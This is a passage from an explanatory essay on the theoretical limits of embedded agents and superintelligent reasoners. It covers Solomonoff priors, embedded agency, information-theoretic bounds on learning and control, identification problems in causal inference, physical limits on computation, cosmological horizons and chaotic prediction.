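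Solomonoff's weighting makes such links between agents likely from the start. If each agent needs a 1,000-bit program, a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The second universe therefore starts with nearly 2^1,000 times as much weight. Whether this is a strength depends on one's view of evidential decision theory, which the paper defends but others dispute. The framework's main guarantee is modest, because the agents end up close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong about actions it no longer tries.

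### An agent that the environment computes

All the agents so far do their computing outside the environment and send in the results. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, but an outside machine still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment decides what that version will actually be, so it can damage, upgrade or erase the agent.

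Even at this stage, no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that checks the agent's code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Unlike in the two-door example, where the reward depended on the agent's choice, no choice would help here because the reward depends only on the agent's code.

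In the second stage the environment also runs the code, which gives the agent's value a very simple form:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, ρ gives the probability of each possible content, *u* scores the history so far, and γₜ sets how much that step counts. AIXI's formula alternates between sums and maxima, but this one has only a sum, because the world's laws determine everything the agent does once the world is running. The only maximum comes before the first step, when someone chooses the best initial program of at most *l* bits.

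Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule. The agent starts as a small square of cells and scores a point for every step that a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these moving patterns. After a few steps, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

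This model includes damage, self-alteration and limited resources without special rules, but it no longer explains how an agent should reason. Orseau and Ring write that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and even they are part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* objects that the definition needs a sort of superintelligent designer who thinks about the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the definition assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

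### A model that has to fit inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that the central problem is size. AIXI can represent every possible environment and follow each one to the end. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so in their view it can't store even one hypothesis that is true in every detail. Their objection is that AIXI defines rational learning only for an agent much bigger than whatever it is learning about, not that nobody can run AIXI.

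A reflective oracle allows the agent's hypothesis class to contain the agent itself, but it doesn't reduce the agent's size. An agent that must work with simplified models has to decide which details to leave out, switch between coarse and fine descriptions, and think of possibilities it had no room for at the start. Bayesian updating only shifts weight among hypotheses the agent already has, so it doesn't help with any of this.

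A model inside the world can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road while its builders watch, determined to prove the map wrong, so no map of the route can be accurate. The mapmaker may still be able to give accurate probabilities for the possible routes, as in matching pennies, but must give up claiming to know where the road will go.

In the comments on the forum post *Embedded World-Models*, one reader doubted that any ideal like Solomonoff's could guide an embedded agent. The reader argued that such an ideal searches over all the strategies real agents could follow, while a real agent is just one of those strategies. For example, a strong chess player doesn't approximate the rule "consult every possible player and weight their advice by past results", even if her moves agree with it. Another reader replied that perfect chess also requires an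 impossible search, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest.

The impossible search for perfect play in chess can inspire a useful chess program, but the program succeeds because someone found a good way to judge unfinished positions, which the ideal of perfect play does not provide. Similarly, an agent smaller than its world needs to find simplified models that are good enough to act on, and none of the repaired versions of AIXI provides a method for finding them.

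## How much observations can tell an agent, and how much control they give

Apart from what its designers build in, an agent learns about the world only through observations, which it then compares, combines and reasons about. The data-processing inequality limits what this reasoning can achieve. Let *X* be something in the world, *Y* an observation of it, and *Z* whatever the agent works out from *Y*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

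I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is mutual information in bits. So thinking about an observation cannot add information about its source. The proof is short. One can count the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* in either order, so I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The second term on the left is zero, because *Z* has nothing to add about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. The second term on the right can't be negative.

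Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a sensor reports its state correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. If a clerk copies the report with the same error rate, the copy is right 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. After ten such steps, less than 0.01 bits remain, and a clerk who sees only the last copy can't recover the rest, however intelligent they are. *The Telephone Theorem* describes how information disappears over a long chain unless nearly every step preserves it nearly perfectly.

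Thinking can still make information usable. Someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a public key already has the whole message in the information-theoretic sense, because only one text is consistent with the ciphertext and the key. An ordinary computer can't recover that text in any reasonable time, but an agent with unlimited computing power could. More intelligence helps an agent extract information its data already contains, but to learn anything beyond that, it needs more observations.

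### Counting evidence in bits

A series of *n* yes-or-no observations has 2^*n* possible results, so it can single out one hypothesis from at most 2^*n* equally likely ones. Ten observations are enough for 1,024 hypotheses and twenty for about a million, provided that each observation splits the remaining hypotheses in half. Such an observation gives one bit of evidence, and a noisy one gives less. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time needs at least 38 readings to collect 20 bits.

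A lucky observation can rule out more than half of the hypotheses. If only one of 1,024 hypotheses predicts a flash of light, seeing the flash rules out the other 1,023. But the agent will probably see no flash, which rules out only that one hypothesis. On average, watching for the flash eliminates about 0.2 per cent of the probability, compared with 50 per cent for a question that splits the hypotheses evenly.

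A good prior reduces the number of bits of evidence an agent needs. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, while one that starts at one in eight needs about three. A good prior has to come from earlier observations, a designer or luck. Prior probabilities sum to 1, so an agent that favours some hypotheses will need more evidence if one of the others is true. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than its rival needs 20 bits of evidence to become equally probable.

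### General relativity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a very intelligent reader could learn from a little data. In a world where potential Einsteins are common, stars begin to flicker, encoding one bit per second, and stop after 4,194,304 bits. Over the following years, people work out that the bits may form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits support this theory over its main rival.

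Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less favoured than Newton's. He accepts that one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability on average, but thinks people wrongly assume that this limit is close to what humans achieve.

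Three frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, and a program for general relativity might need only thousands, so the raw count doesn't rule out his claim. But successive frames are nearly identical, and many of the bits have nothing to do with gravity.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines what an agent could learn from frames of the apple's fall. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. Each later frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel picture taken with the lens cap on is still black, so a better camera doesn't necessarily provide more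 information.

In Newton's theory, all masses also attract each other, but the frames contain almost no evidence of this. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, accelerate towards each other at about 3 × 10^(−11) metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each would move about a nanometre. A gentle breeze would push on them with billions of times more force than this attraction. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

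Other explanations fit the frames just as well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Even an agent that thought of this object could not tell how its pull depends on distance, because the pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. titotal adds that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were made by computer graphics programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

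To settle the dispute, we have to distinguish considering a hypothesis from confirming it. Solomonoff's learner has a program for general relativity on its list before the first frame arrives, so it doesn't need the apple to consider the theory. Confirming the theory takes observations on which it and its rivals disagree. If its program is 100 bits longer than Newton's, the odds start at 2^100 to 1 in Newton's favour. Both theories fit the frames of the apple equally well, whether there are three or three million, so the odds stay the same. But Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts from the known planets. If the measurement had a typical error of 3 arcseconds, and errors followed a bell curve, this one number would supply nearly 150 bits in favour of general relativity.

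Yudkowsky is therefore right that a powerful reasoner could think of general relativity early, and probably right that human scientists use their data inefficiently. titotal is right that the frames could not confirm the theory, but he is arguing against a stronger claim than the one in the story. He takes the story to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a decently high probability. The phrase "under direct consideration" leaves room for that reading, because a theory with odds of 2^100 to 1 against it is hardly under consideration, and the apple does not improve those odds.

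His spaceship example also slightly supports the opposing view. Einstein built general relativity on the principle that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. A superintelligence that wondered whether its camera was accelerating would be closer to the right hypothesis, but by the same principle it could not tell from any film of the room whether the camera was in a spaceship or on a planet. titotal thinks an AI would need the same experiments people used to discover the laws of physics, but could discover those laws far faster.

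### What more patients cannot tell

More frames of the apple add little to what the agent knows about gravity. For some questions, even infinitely many observations of the same kind would not shrink the gap in the agent's knowledge. Economists call this an identification problem, and Charles Manski has worked on it since the 1980s.

Suppose doctors treat 60 per cent of the patients with some illness, and 70 per cent of those treated recover. What would the recovery rate have been if everyone had been treated? The treated patients who recovered make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of all patients. Nobody knows how the other 40 per cent would have responded to treatment. If none of them would have recovered, the answer is 42 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 82 per cent. In general,

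P(recover | treated) · P(treated) ≤ R ≤ P(recover | treated) · P(treated) + P(untreated)

where R is the recovery rate if everyone were treated. The width of the range is the share of patients who went untreated. Records of another million patients would make the two ends more precise, but they would still be 40 percentage points apart.

The effect of the treatment is even less certain. Suppose half of the untreated patients recovered. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate with nobody treated lies between 20 and 80 per cent. Treating everyone rather than nobody could therefore lower the recovery rate by up to 38 points or raise it by up to 62. When patients either recover or don't, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so nobody can tell from the records alone whether the treatment helps or harms.

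An experiment can close the gap by letting a coin toss decide who gets the treatment. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the treated patients' recovery rate is a good estimate of the rate if everyone were treated. But Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that such ideal trials are rare, because patients drop out or don't follow instructions. If 10 per cent of the treatment group disappear and 70 per cent of the rest recover, the recovery rate for the whole group lies between 63 per cent, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 73 per cent, if all of them did.

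Assumptions can narrow the range too. The most common one is that data are missing at random, so that untreated patients would have recovered at the same rate as treated ones if they had been treated. This gives an exact answer of 70 per cent, but the assumption is doubtful if people chose the treatment because they expected it to help them. A weaker assumption is that the untreated patients' recovery rate under treatment would have been within 10 percentage points of the treated patients' rate. Then R lies between 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 66 per cent and 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 74 per cent. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

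Election polls are an extreme case. In a poll of May 2024, fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 per cent of those who did supported Donald Trump. Dominitz and Manski calculate that without assumptions about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Polls are much more accurate than this in practice, so the assumptions behind them must contain a good deal of truth. Pollsters can test those assumptions against election results, whereas nobody can check what would have happened to a patient under a treatment he did not receive.

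### Whether a superintelligence could fill the gap

Dominitz and Manski ask whether AI could handle such problems better than people. They think intelligence lies mainly in choosing which possibilities to take seriously. An agent that allows only one possibility without good reason has what they call "incredible certitude", while one that allows far too many ignores credible information. They also reject the Legg-Hutter measure's use of Ockham's razor, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be true. A learner with Solomonoff's weighting would assign probabilities to the missing outcomes, but those probabilities would depend partly on its prior, and more records of the same kind could not correct them.

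In the machine-learning studies they reviewed, researchers usually filled in missing values or dropped incomplete cases, typically assuming that data are missing at random. They found no studies that used weaker assumptions, which yield a range of possible answers. They conclude that systems built on the current approach won't do better than humans at finding credible assumptions, though some future form of AI might.

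The bounds apply to every reasoner, but the forecast about AI has much weaker support, because Dominitz and Manski surveyed published methods and did not test whether an AI system would recognise an identification problem when given one. A system trained on the literature on partial identification can calculate the range. It might also find an existing trial that others had overlooked, or use biological knowledge to justify a narrower assumption. Both would be better uses of other data, which the bounds allow.

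An agent can also act sensibly while the gap remains. Dominitz and Manski discuss one rule for this, minimax regret, which is to make the largest possible loss, compared with the best choice, as small as possible. With the numbers above, the agent could lose up to 38 points by treating everyone and up to 62 by treating nobody. If it can treat some patients and not others, the rule is to treat 62 per cent of them, which limits the possible loss to about 24 points. If it picks those patients at random, it will also learn from the results whether the treatment works.

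### How much control an observation buys

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby studied how a regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps something stable despite disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he called his main result the law of requisite variety and expressed it as "only variety can destroy variety". Variety is the number of distinct states something can be in, and it can also be measured in bits. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather, and each heater setting gives a different temperature in each kind. With four settings, even the best regulator leaves at least two possible temperatures, because it must use the same setting for at least two kinds of weather.

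Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for passive buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

The disturbances D have 3 bits of variety and the regulator R has 2, so the outcomes E have at least 1. If thick walls provide 1 bit of buffering, K, the lower limit falls to 0 and the temperature can stay constant.

Ashby's law counts the responses a regulator has, but it also has to know which one to use. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what this knowledge is worth:

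ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X;C)

Here *X* is the state of a system before a controller acts on it, *C* is the action the controller selects, and ΔH is the resulting drop in the system's entropy. ΔH(blind) is the largest drop that any action could achieve without an observation, across all possible starting probabilities. Feedback can therefore improve on the best blind result by at most the mutual information between system and controller.

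Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proves this by treating a controller that has just made an observation as a blind controller with a narrower starting distribution. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the action can then reduce it by at most ΔH(blind).

A lamp that is on or off with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without seeing the lamp, it cannot reduce the entropy, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If it sees the lamp, it can flip the switch whenever the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With the 90 per cent sensor, the lamp ends up off 90 per cent of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop of 0.53 bits,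 which equals the information the sensor provides.

If the controller also has a button that turns the lamp off whatever its state, it needs no information. *Proof Explained* uses the theorem to infer that a system must have information about its environment if it reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could. A lamp that always ends up off is therefore evidence of a sensor only if no such button is available. *Do-Divergence* applies similar reasoning to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a box. To sort *n* molecules, the demon's actions must share at least *n* bits of information with its observations of them.

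A system can have low entropy without being in the state the agent wants. A lamp that is certain to be off, for example, has an entropy of 0 even if the agent wanted it on. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions.

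### What one bit can unlock

One bit of information can still make a large difference in a particular situation. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of 2,048 slots, half on the left and half on the right, so its position has an entropy of 11 bits. One lever tips all the left-hand slots into a tray, another tips all the right-hand slots into the same tray, and the agent can pull only one. If the agent doesn't know which side the ball is on, pulling a lever reduces the entropy to 6 bits. If it does know, it can pull the lever for that side and reduce the entropy to zero. That one bit of information increases the drop in entropy from 5 bits to 11.

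This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ΔH(blind) is the best blind result over all possible starting probabilities. If the ball were certain to be on the left, a blind agent could pull the left lever and remove about 10 bits. The theorem adds one bit to those 10, not to the 5 that a blind agent can expect here.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. He measured optimisation by how much someone could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome. If an agent can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, depending on its goal, it has three bits of optimisation. He conjectured that each additional bit of observation adds at most one bit. Seeing the lamp adds exactly one bit, because an agent that can't see it has no influence on whether it ends up on or off, while an agent that can see it chooses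 freely.

The conjecture is refuted by the example of a safe that has a 20-bit code and contains a panel of a million switches. The agent has one attempt to enter the code and set the switches. Without the code, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it averages about one bit of optimisation. Knowing the code raises this to a million bits. Even a single observed bit can have a large effect. If a 1,000-bit instruction works only when its last bit matches a hidden coin, seeing the coin raises the agent's optimisation from about 500 bits to 999.

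In a later answer, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) asked whether locks would still work in a toy world whose laws are reversible, as the basic laws of physics are. They do, and there is still no upper limit. But reversible laws can't erase information, so the agent may have to use up bits that it has kept in a known state. It also needs to know the laws. Listing the relevant laws one operation at a time takes more bits than the agent gains in control. If the laws are regular, though, a short rule can describe them all, such as one that swaps two whole rows of bits whenever the code matches.

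A code also gives an agent control only if someone has built the safe it opens. A stolen 20-bit password gives a thief great power over a bank account because the bank has connected it to the money, and the same bits would do nothing if entered anywhere else. In dr s's toy world, any laws the agent doesn't know also keep altering the bits it relies on. The number of reliable bits shrinks exponentially over time, so a code is most useful if the agent uses it soon.

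## What physical law lets an agent store, compute and see

An embedded agent that learns the 20-bit code to a safe has to store those bits in some piece of matter. Suppose a universe consists of ten lamps, each on or off, and three of them are the agent. The universe has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, while the agent has 2^3 = 8. However the agent represents the universe, at least one of its eight states must stand for 128 or more of the universe's states. Any part with fewer distinguishable states than the whole must likewise use at least one state to stand for more than one state of the whole, regardless of its intelligence.

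An agent that is part of a universe can still store a short law that covers the whole, such as "each lamp copies its left-hand neighbour". If the universe also began in a simple state, the law and the starting state together describe everything that ever happens in it. The agent could store this description but could not expand it all at once, because a list of every lamp's state needs more room than the agent has. If the starting state had no pattern, even the law and starting state would be too long to store. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) adds that a physical agent also has a finite computing speed and a finite channel to the world, and concludes that the agent must compress the world because it cannot hold a full copy.

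Limited storage also restricts what an agent can know about itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that a full self-model would be as big as the whole agent. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit using many electrons, and a vast number of arrangements of those electrons count as the same 1. An agent whose self-model consists of such bits cannot tell these arrangements apart. If two of them later lead to different memories, the agent cannot predict its own memory from its current self-model.

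This last step assumes that tiny differences grow, which may be true of a brain. Engineers design computer memory to prevent this growth, so that every arrangement of electrons that counts as a 1 stays a 1. A computer can therefore have all the information that determines its next logical state without having any about its individual electrons. The diagonal argument is the obstacle to its predicting itself.

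### Limits on memory, energy and speed

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the information *I*, in bits, that a region of radius *R* can hold if it contains energy *E*:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant and *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with all the mass counted as energy, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Black holes reach the limit, and ordinary matter stays far below it. Adding energy to a region of fixed size raises the limit until the region collapses into a black hole, and after that only a larger region can hold more. A black hole one metre in radius would hold about 10^70 bits but have the mass of more than a hundred Earths.

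Rolf Landauer found the minimum energy needed to erase one bit in surroundings at temperature *T*:

E ≥ k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. The reason is that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so if a bit ends up as 0 whatever it was before, the difference must survive somewhere else. If it survives in another bit, the agent has only moved the information. If it passes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

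Physical law sets no minimum on the energy needed for operations that lose no information, such as flipping a bit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only such operations. Erasing information does require a minimum amount of energy, and an agent with a full memory has to erase something whenever it stores a new observation.

The best-known limit on speed comes from Hans Bremermann, who estimated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10^50, where *h* is 2πħ. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a similar limit. A quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least the time

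Δt = πħ / 2E

to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from it. Flipping a bit is a move of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Adding processors doesn't help, because each of *N* processors then has only 1/*N* of the energy and runs *N* times more slowly.

### A kilogram and a universe

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated its memory at 2.1 × 10^31 bits by calculating the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy. That capacity is far below Bekenstein's limit, but the machine would still be at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.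 Correcting its errors would produce about 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

A less extreme computer would store one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter. Lloyd estimates that it could hold about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would be slow, because reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

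*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter bounds than Lloyd's by accounting for gravity. These bounds lower the top speed of his one-kilogram machine about a thousandfold if it works in parallel and a billionfold if it works one step at a time. For the computer made of ordinary nuclei, they lower the top speed by at most a factor of ten.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended the calculation to everything from which a signal could have reached us since the Big Bang. He multiplied the energy of this matter by the age of the universe and divided by ħ:

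operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ

The universe can have performed about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits so far, given a density ρ of 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre and an age *t* of 10^10 years. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10^120, but checking this would require a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. Lloyd also interprets these figures as the minimum number of operations and bits that a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. A computer that occupied only part of the universe could not reach them in the same time.

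The table compares the limits with a leading AI chip of the mid-2020s, which performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second at 700 watts. It counts each operation as 10,000 elementary steps, so the comparisons are rough.

| Limit | Basis | Present machines |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's energy per erased bit | Follows from statistical physics | A chip uses some 20,000 times as much energy per step |
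| Margolus and Levitin's speed limit | Theorem of quantum mechanics | A chip is more than 10^31 times slower per kilogram, though some single quantum bits reach the limit set by their own energy |
| Bekenstein's information limit | Proved for quantum fields when gravity is weak, and widely accepted beyond that | A large storage drive holds about 10^27 times less |
| Memory of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | Estimate | A large storage drive holds about 10^16 times less |
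| Operations performed by the universe | Estimate that ignores factors of ten or so | All computers together had performed about 10^31 by 2001 |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has increased computing power per dollar by about 50% a year. If computing speed per kilogram grew at the same rate, chips would reach Lloyd's limit in about 180 years.

### Four hundred switches

An agent that has to search blindly can use up 10^120 operations on a small problem. A safe with 400 on-off switches has 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, possible settings. If only one setting opens it and the others give no clue, trying them all would take more operations than the universe has had, even at one operation per setting. Doubling the number of operations would allow for only one more switch. A quantum computer can use Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among *N* in about √N steps, but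 that only raises the number of switches to about 800.

The same arithmetic rules out the most general learning methods. By about the 200th symbol, a single prediction by Legg's short predictor could require all the computation available in the universe.

An agent doesn't need to search, however, if the problem has structure it can exploit. If the safe clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the agent needs at most 400 flips. If the agent instead knows 400 independent facts of the form "an odd number of switches 3, 17 and 208 are on", it can find the setting using the elimination method taught in algebra classes. This takes about 400³, or 64 million, steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second.

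Small changes to the clues can make the problem much harder. If each fact says "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 208 is on", nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though programs solve many large problems of this kind in practice. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, the work needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of it. If one is correct, the work grows more slowly than exponentially, though it could still grow too fast for large problems.

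The physical limits therefore cap the number of steps an agent can take, but they don't show how many steps a given problem needs. To prove that an agent can't solve a problem, we also have to prove that no method can solve it within that number of steps, and nobody has done this for most problems of practical interest.

### Cosmic horizons

An agent cannot make up for a missing signal by computing more. The particle horizon is the boundary of the region from which a signal could have reached us by now. Light has been travelling for about 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, but space has expanded in the meantime, so this boundary is now some 46 billion light years away. It keeps moving outwards through the galaxies, so an agent that waits will see more of them.

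The event horizon limits even an agent that waits for ever. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away today will never reach us. The remaining distance grows too quickly for the light to cross it. Astronomers can see many galaxies beyond this horizon as they were long ago, but nobody here will ever see what is happening in them now.

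### Spacetimes that look the same from inside

In general relativity, the local laws an agent finds on its own side of its horizon do not determine what lies beyond it. The theory models a universe as a spacetime, which is the set of all events together with the geometry that connects them. An observer can have received signals only from events in her past. In 1977 David Malament conjectured that in almost every spacetime, no observer could tell from her past which spacetime she lives in. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved a stronger result, that this holds even if the alternative spacetime must obey the same local conditions as hers, such as Einstein's equation.

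The proof uses a method known as the clothesline construction.

1. Choose a list of observers whose pasts together cover the whole spacetime. Each of them has some region that she cannot see.
2. Make one copy of the spacetime for each observer, and place a further copy between each neighbouring pair as a spacer.
3. In each observer's copy, cut slits in a region that she cannot see. Join the edges of each slit to the edges of a matching slit in the next spacer, so that anything entering the slit comes out in the spacer.
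4. The result is one long, connected spacetime. Every small region of it matches a small region of the original, so the same local laws hold. Every observer in the original has a counterpart in the chain with exactly the same past.

No observer in the original spacetime can therefore rule out that she lives in the chain. But an observer in the chain may have a slit in her past and notice that something is odd. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, calls this one-way relation weak indistinguishability. Under strong indistinguishability, no observer in either spacetime could tell them apart. The theorem does not apply to spacetimes in which a single event has everything in its past. Any such spacetime allows an object to travel into its own past.

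Manchak extended the theorem in 2011 by removing one point from a spacer. The rival spacetime then lacks four global properties that the original may have. One of them is global hyperbolicity, which means roughly that the state of the universe on a single slice of time, together with the laws, fixes everything before and after. Laplace assumed something like this when he gave his intellect the data for one instant. *Determinism and general relativity* (2020) concludes that observation cannot establish global hyperbolicity. The exception to the theorem does not change this, because a universe that allows travel into the past is not globally hyperbolic.

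Linford applies a related theorem to the question of whether the universe had a beginning. He argues that a beginning requires at least that every history is finite towards the past and that all observers can agree on which direction is the past. Any spacetime that meets both conditions is weakly indistinguishable from one with no consistent time order. An observer therefore cannot establish from her data alone that her universe had a beginning, even if it did.

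*On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) considers whether the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere, could exclude spacetimes full of slits. It also commends the philosopher John Norton's sceptical view that we can't justify our preference for reasonable-looking spacetimes. Linford gives a partly mathematical reply to the objection that spacetimes full of slits are just mathematical tricks. For the standard models of an expanding universe filled with dust, he uses techniques common in astrophysics to construct rivals that share several physically interesting properties with the originals, but in which some points have no singularity in their past.

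Solomonoff's learner would favour the spacetime without slits because it has a shorter description, and may well be right. But no observation by anyone in that spacetime could change the odds between the two, just as films of a falling apple cannot be used to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. The theorems don't rule out learning the local laws, since the rival spacetimes share them. According to *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016), cosmologists today worry more about other gaps in their evidence than about global structure.

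### Astronomers who arrive too late

Some evidence is available only for a time. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) describes what astronomers will see in the far future if dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Gravity will pull our galaxy and its nearest neighbours together into one. In about 100 billion years, the expansion will have carried all other galaxies beyond the event horizon. Their last light will then stretch to ever longer wavelengths until nobody can detect it.

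The other evidence for the Big Bang will fade too. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, will be about a trillionth as intense as it is now after 100 billion years. Before the universe is 50 times its present age, the wavelength will be so long that the thin gas between the stars will keep the radiation out of the galaxy. The early universe also left a mixture of light elements, with helium making up about a quarter of the mass. Stars will raise helium's share to nearly 60 per cent and destroy most of the deuterium.

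These future astronomers could not conclude from general relativity that the universe is expanding. The theory implies that a universe must expand or contract only if matter is spread evenly through space, and they would see one island of stars in an empty, static universe, much as astronomers around 1900 did. They could use the oldest stars and the amount of helium to work out that their island had a finite age, but Krauss and Scherrer think they would be unlikely to infer a Big Bang.

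Krauss and Scherrer go further and claim that no observation or experiment could then reveal the expansion. This seems too strong, because the astronomers could send a probe out of the galaxy. After several million light years, it would pass the point where gravity could hold it back, and the expansion would carry it away faster and faster. Its signals would arrive at longer and longer wavelengths. The experiment would take at least millions of years, and the astronomers would need some reason to try it. They would not need the experiment if someone had kept records of today's observations.

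## Measured limits of prediction

An agent can have a clear view of a system and still be unable to forecast it if the system is chaotic, because small errors then grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ and grows at the rate λ reaches the size δe^(λt) after time *t*. If Δ is the largest error the agent can tolerate, its forecast stays useful for the time

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

When Δ is the typical error of a guess based on long-run averages, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that guess.

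Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, and that an error of 6.4 degrees makes the forecast useless. A starting error of 0.1 degrees reaches that size after six doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate add about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, and extend the forecast to about 16 days. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to about 26 days. Heninger and Johnson call this pattern logarithmic returns. More computing power can remove errors of calculation, but the rate at which errors grow is a property of the system, and the size of the starting error depends on the instruments.

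Under this formula, an agent that could keep reducing δ could forecast as far ahead as it liked. Whether it can keep reducing δ depends on the physics of the system.

### A game of pinball

Pinball is one of the examples in Heninger and Johnson's investigation because small errors in predicting the ball's path grow quickly. Suppose a ball hits a round pin almost head-on, with their centres 2 centimetres apart at contact. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of the expected line, it hits a different part of the curved surface and leaves at a different angle. By a rough calculation, the error is about ten times as large by the time the ball has travelled 10 centimetres to the next pin.

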